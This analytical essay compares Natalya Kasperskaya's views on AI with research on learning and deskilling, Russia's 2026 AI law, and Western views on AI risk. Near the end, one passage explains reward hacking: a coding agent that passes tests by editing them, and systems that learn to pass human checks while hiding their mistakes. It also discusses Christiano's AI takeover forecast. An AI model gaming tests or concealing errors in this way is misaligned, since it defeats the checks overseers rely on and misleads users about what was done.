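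During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had only books. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the book group. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so their good practice marks had misled them about their own ability. GPT-4 also made many mistakes on these problems. A current model would not, which would remove one cause of the poor exam results but perhaps make copying even more tempting.

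These two experiments agree with each other more than the wider research does. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52 of which (about 3%) could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. With so few usable studies, the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that chatbots are making pupils less capable or that they improve learning.

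### Skills that people lose

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen during a bowel examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

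Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the system, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill caused all of the fall, roughly one in 17 patients examined without AI had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

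But this was an observational study, and patients or workloads may have changed too. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier figure. Deskilling alone can't easily explain that if the system helps at all. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, so the study justifies a proper trial, but it does not establish that three months with AI makes a doctor worse.

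### Does it matter if some skills disappear?

People have given up many skills without regret. Few accountants can add long columns in their heads as fast as their predecessors, and their clients are no worse off. Some in the Russian technology industry expect a similar change in programming. Anastasia Cherkesova, in *Разработчики будут реже писать код через 3–5 лет*, describes a near future in which developers write less code and spend more time setting up AI agents and checking the agents' work. The internet entrepreneur German Klimenko distinguishes coders, whose numbers are falling, from programmers, who remain in demand, according to Regions.ru's *Кодеры и программисты* (2026).

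This reply is sound for a skill whose only use was to produce the output. If a good system is always available and does the job better, a doctor's unaided detection rate matters mainly when the system is down. The reply is less convincing for skills that people also need to supervise the system. A calculator's failures are usually obvious, but when both the doctor and the software overlook an adenoma, there is no sign that anything went wrong.

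According to SecurityLab's *Срочно учите математику и алгоритмы* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued that programmers with fundamental knowledge will outpace the rest tenfold. Although Hassabis sells AI and Kasperskaya sells protection from its side effects, his view fits her July forecast of a new layer of staff who manage AI. Those staff will have to find errors in code they did not write, which is where Shen and Tamkin's AI-assisted programmers did worst. Today's supervisors mostly learned by doing the routine work themselves. A company that gives all of that work to AI agents will need another way to train their successors.

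## How does she differ from Russian promoters of AI and from Western voices on AI risk?

Kasperskaya's caution has been tested in practice once, during the drafting of Russia's first AI law. The group she joined in 2025 wanted to limit risky uses of AI, but parliament passed a law to support the industry instead. The government defends the law for much the same reason that she criticises it.

### The law and her criticism of it

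The first public draft of Russia's AI law appeared on 18 March 2026. The law firm BGP's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) describes the draft as covering the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI. Its provisions included a category of "trusted models", rules on liability and a ban on cross-border AI products. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential council on civil legislation objected to parts of the draft because it thought they contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The government then dropped all three provisions.

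It sent the new version to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June. That day Kasperskaya pointed out that the title no longer included the word "regulation", and said that even Microsoft Excel fitted the bill's definition of AI, according to Nakanune.ru's *Касперская: Под определение ИИ в законопроекте подходит Microsoft Excel* (2026). A week later she told Nakanune.ru that the government had rushed the bill in to suit business, without public hearings, while a parliamentary working group was still preparing its own. On 8 July, when the Duma passed it, she told BFM.ru that she could not see why the country needed the law in this form. By 11 July, also on BFM.ru, she was calling the single week between submission and adoption unprecedented for the IT industry.

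The interval was actually 13 days, which is still very short for a country's first law on AI. Her point about hearings also needs qualifying, because the digital ministry held a public consultation from 18 March to 15 April (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). But that consultation was on the March draft, so nobody could have used it to comment on provisions that the government rewrote in June.

The upper house approved the law on 17 July, and President Putin signed it on 26 July, according to Vesti's *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России* (2026). Its main provisions took effect on 1 September.

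*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes the draft law as a framework of just 13 articles. The law defines AI in general but applies its rules to "large foundation models", which must have at least a billion parameters (the weights of a neural network), handle many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. YandexGPT, Sber's GigaChat and ChatGPT all qualify, but Excel does not. Kasperskaya's Excel example may therefore show that the general definition is careless, but that carelessness has little practical effect.

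Two kinds of Russian AI model can receive state support. The developer of a "sovereign" model must be Russian, must have built the model itself and must be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training. A "national" model may contain openly licensed foreign components, so a company can build one on a Chinese model such as Qwen. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government has not yet decided how compliance with these values will be checked.

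### Does the law only prescribe the use of AI?

Kasperskaya complained that a law meant to contain the risks of neural networks now merely prescribes their use. She is largely right about the change of purpose. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) also describes a much narrower law, without trusted models or a detailed division of liability. Even labelling AI-generated video and audio is voluntary, although large online platforms will have to give users a way to do it.

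"Prescribes" is less accurate. The law lets the government decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models, and its explanatory note links this restriction mainly to state information systems. The government could therefore dictate which model an office uses, but the office could presumably still choose to use none.

Some safety duties also remain. From 1 March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation good enough for others to judge whether the model is safe to use. Pepeliaev Group notes that these duties do not extend to other developers. A company can avoid them by not applying for either status, so they work more like a condition of state support than a minimum standard for the market.

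According to Denuo, the law does not cover computer vision or specialised machine learning, so it leaves out much of biometrics, one of the subjects of her June article for Kommersant. A typical face-recognition system would not be covered, and her own company's software for assessing employees probably would not be either.

She has also argued that the law serves Yandex and Sber. Other critics told BFM.ru that it could entrench the largest companies and does not protect citizens' rights, though some in the industry preferred the new text to the old one. The complaint that it favours large companies is more convincing for sovereign models, since few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. But a smaller company could adapt an open foreign model and rent space in a Russian data centre, and it would then get the same right to train on publicly available works without infringing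 copyright.

### How the promoters answer her

Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who heads the government's staff, gave the official answer on 7 July in Vesti's *Григоренко объяснил, зачем в России принимают закон об ИИ* (2026). He said that the AI bill contained no restrictions or bans and was purely about development. He and Kasperskaya roughly agree on what is in the bill but disagree about whether that is a fault.

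He argued that countries rather than companies now compete in AI, and that every country supports its own developers, so Russia needs a legal way to tell which models are Russian before it can help them. He presented the law as a framework for later regulation to build on. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) summarises the explanatory note, which adds the aims of faster development, technological independence, more efficient government and an innovative economy, as well as the safety of individuals and society.

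Putin's February 2026 decree setting up a presidential commission on AI has a similar emphasis. Its stated purpose is to make policy more efficient in creating AI and introducing it into the economy, social services and public administration, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). Much of Russian business seems to share this priority. Kommersant reported in late November that Russian companies worried more about falling behind the AI giants than about losing control of the technology.

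Kasperskaya does not object to supporting domestic technology. She also agrees with Grigorenko that AI will not replace people completely, which he said in April and she said in July.

Kasperskaya and the Russian government disagree about whether AI raises productivity and whether this should be proved before AI is widely adopted. The government wants to speed up adoption because it expects efficiency gains. In June 2026 Kasperskaya said that nobody had yet proved AI's economic value for business, a remark that RT's *Касперский: ИИ не перехватит управление у человека* (2026) quotes from another outlet. A promoter could reply that a country has to try AI to find out whether it is economically worthwhile. That is reasonable for a pilot project that an office can switch off, but less so for a system that decides benefit claims.

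Supporting the industry first and writing the limits later also has some merit. Strict liability could destroy a small domestic industry while foreign models continued to improve, and detailed rules written in 2026 might be obsolete by 2028. But systems are hard to change once ministries depend on them. The law provides for this difficulty. The operator of a state system that already uses a foreign model on 1 March 2027 and keeps its data in Russia may have until September 2032 to switch. Limits on risky uses would probably need similar delays if they came after adoption.

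Russia also looks rather far from technological independence. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) argues that almost all the country's major AI systems are built on foreign models and that it has almost no sovereign AI. If so, the "national" category mostly gives official status to Russian work built on foreign models. This may still be useful, since a copy of an open model on a Russian server keeps running if its foreign developer withdraws, but the Russian company would depend on that developer for the next version.

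Others in the Russian establishment also want more protection from AI. In Vesti's *Сенатор Пушков: законы об ИИ нужны, чтобы защитить население от расчеловечивания* (2026), Senator Alexei Pushkov called the law "only the beginning" and, according to the headline, said AI laws are needed to protect people from "dehumanisation". Gennady Zyuganov, the Communist leader, has called for public control over AI. Both use broader terms than she does, and those terms give a bank no guidance on handling a leak.

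### Eugene Kaspersky

RT's article pairs her remark about business value with her former husband's view that AI will not take control from people.

In his 2016 essay, Kaspersky compared the AI boom to a soap bubble. He complained that start-ups were relabelling decades-old machine learning as artificial intelligence, and that no significant AI company in cybersecurity had made a profit. This resembles Kasperskaya's later doubt about AI companies' finances, but he was defending the technology against people who oversold it. His own company already relied on machine learning to detect nearly all attacks, and he feared that a crash would put people off it for years, which did not happen. He also said, half-jokingly, that machines were "theoretically likely" to escape their algorithms in the distant future.

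By April 2025 Kaspersky was more dismissive. In *AI-Apocalypse Now*, he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) was impossible with current technology, and that neither his generation nor its children needed to worry. He admitted that he was no AI expert and included his colleagues' views, some of which differed from his. Vladimir Dashchenko, who works on industrial security, thought such AI would arrive soon, while the company's head of AI research would not say whether it could destroy humanity.

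In June 2026 he went further and said that AI "categorically" could not take control. He reasoned that it is only an advanced search system and cannot invent anything new. As evidence, he said he had given an AI system a puzzle he had made up, and that it failed because the answer was not on the internet.

One failed puzzle proves very little, and in the following months AI produced new mathematical proofs that contradicted his premise. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a program that only recombines known methods can still delete a database if someone gives it the password.

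He seems to have accepted something like this by November. His column for the magazine Expert, *Это не наша война* (2026), discussed how AI agents are changing cybersecurity. According to IT之家's *卡巴斯基CEO警告：AI短期内未必毁灭人类，但正成为黑客新武器* (2026), he had believed that language models could do no serious damage unless someone let them near the "red button". Now he thinks that an agent with enough permissions might press it. He had also expected AI-assisted attacks to become much more common in about five years, but the capability arrived in under two. He still regards the models as mathematics rather than awakening machines, and does not expect them to destroy or rule humanity in the near future.

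Both of them therefore became more worried that month, she by how quickly AI can write software and he by what agents can do with access to other people's systems.

### Christiano, Hinton and the risk of takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). By AI takeover he means that AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

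The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a less drastic position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities.

The table compares these positions with the Russian ones. Entries in italics are inferences from a person's diagnosis rather than stated views.

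| | How capable is AI? | Main danger | Who is responsible? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasperskaya | Improving fast at software, but still inaccurate | Leaks, fraud and false output; perhaps lost industries | *The state, and the staff who check output* | Limit risky uses, certify products, keep people in charge |
| Grigorenko | A helper that will not replace people | *Falling behind other countries* | *The government* | Support Russian models now and regulate further later |
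| Eugene Kaspersky | Not awake, but able to act through agents | Attackers who use agents | *Attackers, and whoever grants permissions* | *Restrict what agents can reach* |
| Christiano and Hinton | Close to superintelligence, in Hinton's view | Loss of control | *Developers, who choose what training rewards* | *Change those rewards and find reliable means of control* |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Transformative, but uneven across tasks | *Institutions that adapt badly* | *Institutions as well as developers* | Reform institutions and make society more resilient |

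Her warnings cover banks, jobs, the law and copied software, but not AI takeover. This does not mean she thinks takeover is impossible, since journalists who ask her about a bill or an office suite give her no particular reason to mention it. Eugene Kaspersky's denial in June is not evidence of her opinion either.

Her practical advice can still be compared with Christiano's argument. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If developers reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the reward by fixing the code or, if it can access the tests, by changing them. Enough of this training could make a system good at appearing to have done the work.

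A person who checks the output is then a weaker safeguard than Kasperskaya assumes, because the system may have learned to pass that kind of check. Certification has the same problem if it relies on tests that the model can recognise or exploit. Her remedy works best against ordinary errors, such as a wrong figure in a contract, and may fail against a system that has learned to hide its mistakes.

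A takeover would require much more than gaming a test, however. A system would have to pursue control over a long period, get access to enough of the world's infrastructure and defeat the people trying to stop it. Three years is a very short time for all of that, and one expert's forecast, even Christiano's, is not conclusive. But the forecast does affect how much delay seems acceptable. Its three years end in November 2029, when some Russian state systems may still have almost three years left to replace their foreign models.

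### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

This position is the closest to hers among the Western ones. The three researchers see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and much of the work she wants people to supervise is open-ended. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence must follow.

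But in November 2026, when the copied office software made her fear for the whole software field, she was arguably more alarmed than the researchers are about the speed of economic change. They would see the copying as only the start of a slow process, because customers would still have to move their files and retrain their staff.

Kasperskaya is not yet worried about mass job losses because the AI companies' finances are weak. Kapoor and his co-authors, by contrast, expect organisations to adapt slowly whether or not AI companies make a profit. If the companies became profitable, her reason for waiting would disappear but theirs would not.

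Their main recommendation, greater resilience, suits her own best example rather well. A delay on large payments to new recipients might stop a bank customer from sending savings to a telephone scammer, while a rule for AI developers would not. The 2026 law contains no such measure, and it is not clear that the liability rules and trusted models in the March draft would have helped those customers.
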